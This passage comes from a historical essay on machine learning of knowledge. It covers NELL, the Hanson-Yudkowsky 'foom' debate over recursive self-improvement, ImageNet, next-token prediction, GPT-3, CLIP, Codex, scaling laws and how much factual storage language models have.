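Lenat and Feigenbaum's graph shows a program reading faster as it learns more. NELL's published totals allow a rough test of this. NELL accepted about 3,700 facts a cycle in its first 66 cycles. After 1,064 cycles, it held 3.81 million facts with high confidence, by much the same standard, which averages about 3,600 a cycle. Cycles had also slowed from one a day to one every two and a half days on average, and NELL had about four times as many categories and relations to fill. The later total excludes facts that NELL had dropped, so the comparison is inexact, but it shows no sign of acceleration.

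Computing power was part of the problem. NELL's group had a program that proposed 86,000 new relations based on verbs, far more than NELL's hardware and software could handle. Google had much more computing power, but its published results do not show its Knowledge Vault accelerating either.

Noise mattered more because programs that rely on repetition find the common facts first and then have to work with rarer ones, which have less evidence. When NELL collected names of emotions, it started with "gladness" and "loneliness" and later got to "cavilingness". Better checks would have kept out more errors, but there would still have been less evidence for the rare facts.

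The programs were probably limited most by what they could represent. NELL stored names in categories and links between pairs of names. It could not reason about time or space, and it could not improve its method for picking out noun phrases by reading more, because that method was fixed. Learning a thousand more cities might help it recognise another list of cities, but would not help it work out which kind of pen a box could be in. Hearst's patterns had let programs learn from sentences without understanding them, but the facts gathered this way did little to help the programs understand other sentences.

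Mitchell and colleagues thought neural networks, which represent a word or phrase as a list of numbers instead of an entry in a category, might offer a solution. They had recently added one to NELL, starting from lists that another group had already trained. For new noun phrases, the category it ranked first among NELL's 293 was correct 88 per cent of the time.

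## The bottleneck in the debate over an intelligence explosion, from 2007

By the time NELL started, researchers had watched learning programs stop improving for half a century. Some concluded that every such program would, and called the hope of building one that kept improving itself the "bootstrap fallacy". In *Self-improving AI* (2007), J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who also wrote about nanotechnology, weighed the arguments for and against this view. Hall agreed that learning programs had repeatedly stopped improving, but did not think that all of them must.

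He divided the earlier systems into those that learned from experience, but only within a field chosen in advance, and general ones that gained knowledge only when somebody programmed it in. One explanation is that the evidence alone leaves too many conclusions open, so any learner has to favour some over others. A strong preference makes learning fast in subjects it fits and poor in all others, while a weak one leaves the learner too much to search. Programs that wrote other programs met the same limit as AM and EURISKO, because a bigger program can change in many more ways and few of the changes help.

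Hall answered that evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, so by this reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. Science has not stopped either. Individual scientists get stuck in their preferences, but a community can try many different ones. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible but probably takes a community of AIs, each as able as a research scientist.

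### How fast could one machine improve itself?

In *Singularity, part 3*, a February 2009 essay for the Foresight Institute, Hall estimated how fast an AI could improve itself. He guessed that about 30,000 people were working on the science of intelligence, and assumed that together they improved it at the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. His figures imply a rate of about 60 per cent a year. One researcher's share is 0.6 ÷ 30,000, or 0.002 per cent a year. An AI as able as one researcher, working full-time, would therefore take about 35,000 years to double its ability. If only 300 people had been doing the work, it would still take about 350 years. Hall suggested that such an AI get a job as an accountant instead and spend its salary on better hardware.

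Hall then imagined that all 30,000 researchers resigned and were replaced by 30,000 copies of the AI, with the researchers' salaries used to rent computers for the copies. If hardware and software each improve at 60 per cent a year, compounded continuously, the effective workforce grows by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3, every year and reaches about 5 billion in a decade. He considered this an upper limit.

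Both calculations start with an equally clever AI, and their results differ because of the number of copies. Anyone who owned such a system would presumably run as many copies as they could afford, so the second calculation seems much more relevant. Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs in which language models were useful.

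### Hanson's case for content

The economist Robin Hanson connected the argument to Lenat's theory. In late 2008 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI might go from unremarkable to far beyond everyone else in weeks or even hours, a jump both men called "foom". Hanson also expected AI to improve quickly, but across the whole economy.

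Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed about Lenat ten years earlier. In a 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky quoted Hanson's argument that if AI needed only half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as an expert. Yudkowsky replied that the central idea of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. Hanson had also pointed out that Lenat himself took EURISKO to show the need for many small pieces of knowledge, to which Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong."

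Hanson returned to the point in a December 2008 post titled "I Heart Cyc". He found Lenat's diagnosis of EURISKO reasonable and summarized it as the view that architecture, the general design of a thinking machine, is overrated. If so, a team with a brilliant new design still has to collect an enormous amount of content, with no special advantage in doing so. Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the mouse and other computer tools in the 1960s, partly to help it build better tools. Engelbart was years ahead of everyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team never became radically more productive. Hanson thought most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He also expected AI designs to converge, which would make improvements easier to share.

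Hanson (2011) wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that foom would require one team's AI to find new insights more efficiently than all the other teams that share their results put together. If a team does 1 per cent of the world's AI research, an insight that makes it ten times as productive raises its output to only about a tenth of everyone else's combined. It would need a gain of about a hundredfold to match them, and it would have to keep the insight secret.

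Hanson's argument was much weaker on where the content would come from. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge because he saw no comparable source, and he thought programs would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary writing. One reader asked whether a sceptic really expected an AI to ignore databases like Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia, then Google Books and the open web. Language models later did roughly that. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc did not learn fast and might have the wrong content or format. But if the wrong format can make millions of facts nearly useless, design matters more than he had acknowledged.

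### Yudkowsky's case for insight

Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no knowledge to import. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play as before. Cyc might still count and check simple logic, but he thought the rest was "fake knowledge", because only the human reader knew what a name like "Paris" meant.

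Hanson objected that replacing every word a person hears with a random symbol would ruin that person's conversation too. Another reader made the better objection that the relations among symbols limit what they can stand for. "The cat is on the mat" could be about almost anything once random symbols replace the names, but if the system also describes the pupils of the first thing's eyes, a dog no longer fits. Later evidence supports this second objection, since language models receive words as arbitrary numbers and still learn a great deal from how people use them together. Cyc probably struggled because it contained too few of the relations between its symbols, not because the symbols were arbitrary.

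EURISKO interested Yudkowsky more, because it could rewrite the rules it used to rewrite its rules. In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that the program stalled because it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Its changes to itself were either blind or produced by simple rules. Hanson could have replied that abstract knowledge is still knowledge, so he and Yudkowsky differed partly over which kind was missing. Lenat thought it was millions of ordinary facts, whereas Yudkowsky thought it was a few deep principles and guessed in a live debate in 2011 that about ten more insights would be enough.

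He used an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, to explain why rewriting oneself is not enough. Suppose the compiler makes itself 20 per cent faster and uses the time it saves to look for more improvements. The next round brings the total gain to 24 per cent and the one after that to 24.8. The total never passes 25. If each gain leads to *k* times as much further gain, a first gain of *g* adds up to

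*g* + *kg* + *k*²*g* + … = *g*/(1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1.

Here *k* is 0.2. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky thought *k* had been below 1 for Engelbart, because a computer mouse cannot design a better mouse, and that EURISKO's improvements had also led to too few further improvements. He expected a sharp change once an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

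Yudkowsky also compared an AI improving itself to investing in bonds. If an investor spends the interest, the total payout is *y* = *mt* and grows in a straight line. If she reinvests it, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the investment grows exponentially. Human researchers improve computers without becoming cleverer themselves, but an AI that improved its own design would be like the investor who reinvests. He concluded that such an AI's progress would either peter out or accelerate rapidly, and would be very unlikely to continue at a speed people could keep up with.

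A reader pointed out that *m* can be any number. The investment doubles in about 35 years at 2 per cent a year and in about four months at 200 per cent, so the equation alone doesn't establish whether growth is slow or fast. Similarly, a *k* above 1 in the compiler model means that improvement continues, but it doesn't determine how long each round takes. If each round requires months of experiments or a great deal of new content, Hanson's objection still applies.

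Yudkowsky agreed that he could not calculate the speed and looked for evidence in human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report reprinted in the debate book, he asked how much a given effort to improve thinking increases ability. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Natural selection had produced these without an enormous increase in effort, so he saw no sign of steeply diminishing returns near the human level. Hanson thought people had pulled ahead because language let them accumulate what others had learned. He argued that people with somewhat better brains, left alone in a forest, would still lose to everyone else. The history fits both accounts, because the ability to learn from others is itself a feature of the human brain.

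### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his side, because the program had used none of the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries and had surpassed it in days. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much content.

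Hanson's reply seems right about Go. The rules fit on a page and a computer can apply them perfectly, so the program could generate all the experience it needed. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, started by imitating human players. But Hanson's reply also made his theory harder to test, since only a general system could now be evidence against it.

### Scoring the debate

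After GPT-4 was released in 2023, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, compared the debate's predictions with what had happened and gave Hanson a slight lead overall.

| Question | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | Copies, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, weakly |
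| Will AI systems easily share content and improvements? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
| How important is computing power? | Very | Much less than algorithms | Hanson |
| Does an AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Yes | Much less than Hanson thinks | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | No, it takes many small ones | Yes | Depends on the interpretation |

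The verdict on computing power is the most secure. In 2008 Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as clever as a person, and nobody has come close to running one on such a machine.

Commenters disputed several of the others. Some would have given Yudkowsky the point on sharing, because companies mostly train new models from scratch and cannot simply move a fact from one language model to another. This is true of finished models, but researchers constantly copy each other's methods and often train one model on another's answers, and Hanson's economic argument depends only on that kind of sharing.

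The sharpest disagreement was over what Hanson had predicted. One commenter thought his view implied that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could not work, because intelligence would need custom engineering for each skill. Hanson's admiration for Cyc supports that reading. But in 2011 he credited recent successes in AI to cheaper hardware and to large amounts of data outperforming elegant theories, which fits deep learning quite well.

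Yudkowsky's record is no easier to judge. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he described GPT-3, an early large language model, as a defeat for Hanson. He recalled arguing that people design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", so a general method should work across many fields. The reviewer could not find that argument in the book, though Yudkowsky had argued there that human-level skill in one field would probably bring skill in others.

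### Which of them was right?

Hanson was right that content matters. Language models became broadly competent only when companies trained them on a large share of everything people had written. But his case against foom also relied on content being slow to collect, and written knowledge turned out to be quick to collect. Anyone with enough computers could copy the web, so the price of computers replaced content as the limit on small projects.

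Yudkowsky was arguably right about hand-entry, since one general method learned to translate, write programs and answer questions without anyone entering the rules for each. But he had expected the method to come from deep insight, without vast computing power or much human knowledge, and the one that worked needed a great deal of both.

Probably neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw a simple method for learning content at scale. Hanson had most of the necessary ideas by 2011 but still hoped for something like Cyc. One of Yudkowsky's readers came closer in 2008, suggesting that a working AI's code would be fairly short and that its mind would consist of a vast number of learned connections. The reader added that such an AI might find its own mind too tangled to redesign.

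This outcome leaves the question of foom open, because an AI that designs better AI has to discover things that people don't already know. Hanson's argument is still strong there if progress consists of thousands of small findings that each take an experiment, while Yudkowsky's is strong if a few findings make the rest much easier.

Neither man has changed his mind much about the main question. AI Impacts, a research group, reports Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, and that human uniqueness came from several modest improvements to the brain. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he still considered it unlikely that one system would find a way to improve itself that was far better than everyone else's. Yudkowsky told Ngo that AI had needed so much computing power because of researchers' limitations, not because of any basic fact about computer science.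 In 2008 his institute had wanted to design a self-improving AI itself, but in March 2023 he called in *Time* for governments to shut down large computing clusters and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares say that companies grow AI systems without understanding how they work.

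## Learning from unlabelled text, images and code, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 a neural network beat hand-designed vision programs by learning which features of a photograph mattered, but people had labelled all 1.2 million of its training photographs. Over the next ten years researchers found ways to train networks on text, images and code that nobody had labelled for that purpose.

### ImageNet

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began at Princeton in 2007. They took its categories from WordNet, the hand-built thesaurus that Hearst had tried to extend, and used search engines to find pictures for each one. Li (2010) reports in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* that an average of only 26 per cent of the pictures found for mammals showed the right animal.

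Li's team planned for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures each, and wanted about three people to check every picture. At two pictures a second, one person would need 19 years of nonstop checking. Li concluded that no graduate student would want the job. The team also considered having programs do part of it, but Li and Deng (2017) explain in *Where have we been?* that a collection labelled by machine could be no better than the best programs of the time.

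In 2008 ImageNet's creators turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid small amounts to do small tasks. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries eventually took part. Some first had to pass a quiz on the category's definition, because a "keyboard" in WordNet can also be a rack for keys. By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this kind of labelling "ghost work". The workers were still entering knowledge by hand, but like the Penn Treebank's annotators, they only had to judge examples.

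From 2010 the team ran a yearly competition with 1,000 of the categories. Most vision researchers then believed they had to design a vision program's features by hand. In a new prologue to the reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Their network had 60 million parameters and trained for five or six days on two graphics chips. In the 2012 competition, the correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. By 2016 the best error was about 3 per cent.

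The need for labels limited this approach. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit for each of the network's parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues had to enlarge their training set by cropping and mirroring the pictures. A much larger network would need many more labels, or some other source of right answers.

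### Predicting the next token

Self-supervised learning uses answers that the data already contain. For text, a program hides the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the network predicts it from the tokens before it. The network scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then calculates the error, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave the hidden token.

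Suppose the text begins "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1, the error is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If it gave 0.9, the error is 0.11. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has an error of 10.8. The program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, which raises the score of "Paris" and lowers the others. The push on the score of "Paris" is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of "Paris", so it is nine times as strong when *p* is 0.1 as when it is 0.9.

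Overconfidence also increases the error. Suppose "Paris" follows those words in 90 of 100 passages and "a" in the other ten. A network that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 has an average error of 0.33, while one that predicts 0.99 and 0.01 has an average error of 0.47. The error is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

Over a large body of text, a network can reduce its prediction error by learning many different things. Grammar helps because a plural verb is more likely than a singular one after "The keys to the cabinet". Facts about France help it predict sentences about France. Some reasoning helps too. If someone in a story puts twelve eggs in a bowl and takes out five, a network that can subtract will be better at predicting how many are left, and it can't memorise every such story. But a network gains much more from learning subject-verb agreement,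 which matters in nearly every sentence, than from learning subtraction, which matters in very few. It also gains by predicting what people write, whether or not what they write is true.

### From word2vec to GPT-3

A neural network can use what it learns about one word to predict others with similar meanings, whereas earlier n-gram models predicted words by counting sequences. In 2013, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues described a fast way to do this, later known as word2vec, in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. Each word has a list of numbers, and training adjusts these lists to help predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. Training on 1.6 billion words took less than a day.

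Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists of numbers, and arithmetic on these lists can recover relations between words. If you take the list for "biggest", subtract "big" and add "small", the nearest remaining word is often "smallest". The same calculation matched capitals to countries. NELL's builders had to name each relation in advance, but word2vec learned from text in which no relations were labelled. With 783 million words of text and 600 numbers per word, it correctly answered only 50 per cent of such questions about common words, and with 50 numbers per word it answered 23 per cent.

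Word2vec has one list of numbers for "pen", whether the word means a writing tool or a playpen. ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, calculates a new list each time from the whole sentence. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained it to predict both the next token and the previous one. Adding its lists to existing programs set records on six language tests. ELMo's lists scored 69.0 on choosing the right dictionary sense of a word, only slightly above the 65.9 from always choosing WordNet's first sense.

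ELMo also reduced the need for labelled examples. On one task, working out who did what to whom, a program with ELMo did about as well with 1 per cent of the labelled examples as the same program without ELMo did with 10 per cent. This supports Lenat's claim that knowledge speeds up learning, though ELMo got its knowledge from raw text.

The next systems used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It updates the numbers for each token using a weighted mixture of the numbers for other tokens, and learns how to choose the weights. The numbers for a verb can therefore depend directly on those for its subject even with many words in between, which was not possible in a trigram model. In June 2018 OpenAI released the first GPT, short for generative pre-trained transformer. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learned to predict the next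 token in thousands of unpublished books. OpenAI then trained the whole network a little further on labelled examples of each task, and it beat systems designed for specific tasks on 9 of 12 tests.

Google's BERT followed in October. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15 per cent of the tokens at random and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. BERT set records on 11 tasks and scored 80.5 on GLUE, a group of language tests, where GPT had scored 72.8. BERT also trained on about four times as much text as GPT, which may explain part of the gain. Each task still needed its own labelled examples, from 2,500 to 392,000 in the GLUE tests that Devlin and colleagues reported.

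OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, did some tasks without training on examples of them. It matched three of four older systems at answering questions about a passage, though those systems had trained on 127,000 examples. It also summarised an article if someone added "TL;DR:" at the end. But its scores were often poor, and it got only about 4 per cent of one set of factual questions right. OpenAI held back the largest version for nine months, saying it was worried about misuse.

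GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was over a hundred times as large as GPT-2. In OpenAI's May 2020 paper, it answered 71 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly after seeing some solved examples. The best earlier system that also had to answer without looking anything up had scored about 60 per cent, after training for the task. GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly 80 per cent of the time, but five-digit numbers only about 9 per cent of the time. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so GPT-3 cannot simply have remembered the answers.

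| | Year | Training text | What a new task still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 2013 | 6 billion tokens | A program for the task and labelled examples |
| ELMo | 2018 | 30 million sentences | A program for the task and labelled examples |
| GPT | 2018 | 0.8 billion words | Labelled examples |
| BERT | 2018 | 3.3 billion words | Labelled examples |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 40 gigabytes of web pages | A suitable prompt |
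| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 billion tokens | A prompt, usually with a few examples |

### In-context learning

GPT-3 could learn a task from its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. To sort film reviews, for example, a user types in a few reviews, each followed by "good" or "bad", and then a new review. The model predicts the new review's label as the most likely next token, without any change to its parameters. Pretraining encourages this ability because web pages are full of lists, tables and repeated formats, and a network predicts the next entry better if it uses what the earlier ones have in common.

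On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while a version of BERT trained on the full labelled sets scored 69.0. People still had to label data to test the system, but they no longer had to collect a training set for every new use. But the best specially trained system scored 89, and GPT-3 did no better than chance on one part of the test, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

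How much a model learns from the examples in its prompt is debatable. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the labels in these examples with random ones and found that performance barely fell. The examples had apparently served mainly to show the model the subject and format of a task it could already do. A year later Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that "good" meant "bad", and found that the largest models mostly followed the new meaning while small ones did not. Large models therefore probably use the examples both to recognise tasks they can already do and to learn new ones.

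GPT-3 started from random numbers and learned language well enough to answer questions, translate and write passable news articles, without anyone entering facts about the world by hand. This is strong evidence against the claim that a machine needs a large hand-written store of common sense before it can learn from text.

### Images and captions

Networks can also learn from photographs without labels. In contrastive learning, a program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to match each copy with its partner among copies of many other photographs. Google's SimCLR, trained this way in 2020, needed only 1 per cent of ImageNet's labels to do better than AlexNet had done in 2012 with all of them. People still chose the photographs and, by choosing the alterations, decided what the network should ignore.

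In January 2021 OpenAI applied the idea to 400 million pictures from the web with their accompanying text. Its system, CLIP, has one network for images and another for text, and each produces a list of numbers. Training takes 32,768 pairs at a time, compares every picture with every caption, and turns the similarities into probabilities. The error is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right caption for each picture, and to the right picture for each caption. Giving every caption the same probability produces an error of 10.4.

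To sort photographs with CLIP, someone writes captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the closest match for each photograph. Its first choice was right for 76.2 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures, as good as a standard network trained on about 1.3 million of ImageNet's labelled photographs. CLIP's accuracy also fell less on sketches of the same objects, where it got 60 per cent right, against 25 per cent for a network that had learned from ImageNet's labels and did equally well on the photographs. But CLIP got only 88 per cent of handwritten digits right, worse than a very simple program trained on that task, probably because few web pages show handwritten digits with captions.

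People wrote those captions to describe pictures for readers, much as the Canadian translators had written for members of parliament. CLIP's data therefore included human labels, but OpenAI did not have to commission them.

### Code

In July 2021, OpenAI described Codex, a GPT model trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. OpenAI's staff tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems they wrote by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published problems. Each problem described a function in English, and a solution counted as correct only if it ran and passed a set of tests.

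Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. The two models had much the same design, but Codex had 12 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as GPT-3. The comparison clearly supports Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle, since specific knowledge helped more than size did.

With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved about 70 per cent of the problems in HumanEval. If the problems had all been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved practically every one, so it must have failed almost every time on some of them. Codex also had trouble combining simple operations, and each extra one in a chain cut its success rate by a factor of two or three. By 2024, several models could solve more than 90 per cent of HumanEval at the first attempt.

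### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the error in predicting the next token fell in a very regular pattern as networks grew. When no other factor limited performance, the error was proportional to *N*^−0.076 for a network with *N* parameters and to *D*^−0.095 for *D* tokens of text. Ten times the parameters therefore reduced the error by about 16 per cent, and ten times the text by about 20 per cent. A company could train small networks and extrapolate from the results to estimate the error of a far more expensive one, but could not predict from them which abilities it would have.

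Training a network with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computing power, a larger network must be trained on less text. Kaplan's group recommended using most of any increase in computing power to enlarge the network. With ten times the computing power, the network should be about 5.4 times as large and be trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Companies followed this advice, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

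Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised it in March 2022 after training more than 400 networks. They found that size and text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. One of their estimates has the form

error = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28.

The first term is the error that no network can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second comes from having too few parameters and the third from having too little text. DeepMind tested the result by training Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher.

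| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Error from limited size (calculated) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Error from limited text (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 60% | 67.5% |

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reported in 2024 that DeepMind had fitted the constants in this formula badly, but their corrected version still supports equal growth.

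Cyc grew only as fast as people could code its knowledge by hand, whereas language models came to be limited by computing power and text. After Chinchilla, companies collected much more text. Many no longer disclose how much they use for their strongest models, but published figures run to tens of trillions of tokens. In April 2025 Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, some of them generated by other models. That is 120 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

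### The bitter lesson

In March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton (2019) argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first and satisfies them, but that progress then stalls and someone eventually overtakes them with a general method that uses cheaper computing. He gives chess, Go, speech and vision as examples, and names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. He therefore wants researchers to build in only methods that let programs make discoveries for themselves.

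He simplifies the history a little too much. Harpy, the most accurate system in the speech contest that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, was largely hand-built, though he says statistical methods won. Trained models took over later. The essay still describes the long-run trend from SYSTRAN to GPT-3 well.

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), where he argued that human ingenuity had only moved somewhere else. Image networks like the 2012 winner are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same feature detectors at every position in a picture. Their designers built in the fact that a dog is still a dog on the left of the frame. But the networks lacked other knowledge, and one mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks thought no person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red.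 He wrote that researchers who hope to fix this with more labelled pictures are still building in knowledge, and that calling it anything else is "sleight of hand". He also complained that only very large companies could afford such training.

Brooks was right about ImageNet, where tens of thousands of people supplied the labels. His point about convolution has held up less well. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut photographs into patches and gave them to a transformer with almost no built-in knowledge of images. The transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million competition images, but better after training on 300 million. Enough data could replace the knowledge that designers had built into convolutional networks, but training on that much data was expensive, which supports Brooks's complaint about money.

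People also continued to choose the training data. For GPT-2, OpenAI used only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. For GPT-3, it filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes, then trained the network on all of Wikipedia more than three times but on less than half of the filtered web text. These decisions took skill, but the human work no longer grew in step with the number of facts, because one filter works for pages on any subject. Digital's engineers, by contrast, had to write new rules whenever the company sold a new kind of computer.

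Sutton's lesson leaves open whether hand-written rules failed because of their form or because people had to write them. Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, attributes the failure to the need for human writers, and proposes that language models now write the rules so that logic can scale with computing too. If he is right, Cyc's choice of logic was less of a mistake than it seems. His evidence so far is slight, consisting of a grammar that correctly translated 33 sentences into logic after something else had resolved their ambiguities.

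It is also unclear how far the lesson extends. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong asks which problems are enough like search and learning for the lesson to apply, and what to do about the others once returns diminish. Language models use enormous amounts of computation, as Sutton recommended, but they use most of it to learn what people have already discovered. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that they were a good example of his lesson and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

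## What a trained network knows, and where it fails

A network that predicts text well has learned how people write, but it may not have learned facts. To test this, researchers began asking networks factual questions without giving them any reference documents.

### Closed-book tests

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a network as knowing a fact if it ranked the right word first out of about 21,000. BERT got 32 per cent of some 34,000 facts right. A program designed to extract facts got 34 per cent, although the researchers gave it sentences that stated the answers and helped it match the names. BERT did best, at 74.5 per cent, on relations that pair things one to one, such as countries and capitals. On a separate set of dates of birth, it got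 1.4 per cent.

Some of BERT's accuracy came from good guessing. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22 per cent. When Nina Poerner and colleagues removed facts from the test that could be guessed from a name, such as the native language of someone with an Italian-sounding name, BERT's accuracy fell sharply.

Google's T5 faced a harder test because it had to write out its answers. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained it further on questions and answers, then tested it on new questions. On trivia, the score rose from 29 per cent with 220 million parameters to 50 per cent with 11 billion. Extra training at filling in hidden names and dates from Wikipedia raised the score to the level that GPT-3 later beat. Systems that looked things up still did somewhat better. But the marking was too strict.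 When the researchers checked by hand 150 answers marked wrong on another set of questions, 38 per cent were not clear mistakes. One gave an actress's full name instead of her stage name.

### How much a network can store

If larger networks know more, facts presumably take up space in the parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured that space using biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and wrote short biographies from these facts. Nobody can guess random facts, and their information is easy to count. Picking one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and a birth date takes 16. The biographies also gave a place of work, but the employer determined it, so it added no information. The total was about 47 bits per person.

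Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on up to 20 million of these people and calculated the minimum information each network must hold to reach its accuracy. Networks of various designs levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and at about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. When the training data contained seven times as much junk as useful text, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the start of each useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

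*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings of tokens instead. Suppose each token comes from a list of 1,024, so specifying it takes 10 bits. If a trained network gives the right token a probability of one in four, specifying it takes only 2 more bits, so the network has stored the other 8. By this measure, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The two estimates are compatible because continuing a memorised string is a different task from storing a fact in a form that can answer a question.

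At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Cyc's 30 million assertions come to 3 billion bits if each takes 100, so the network has room for nearly five times as much. This comparison is very rough because the 100 bits is an assumption. At 500 bits per assertion, Cyc would total 15 billion bits, slightly more than the network can hold. Many of Cyc's assertions are also general rules from which a program can derive further facts. The network could reach 14 billion bits only with clean, well-repeated facts, and a real network needs some of its parameters for grammar and other skills. But Cyc took decades to write, while a company can train a network of that size in weeks.

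### Where the facts are

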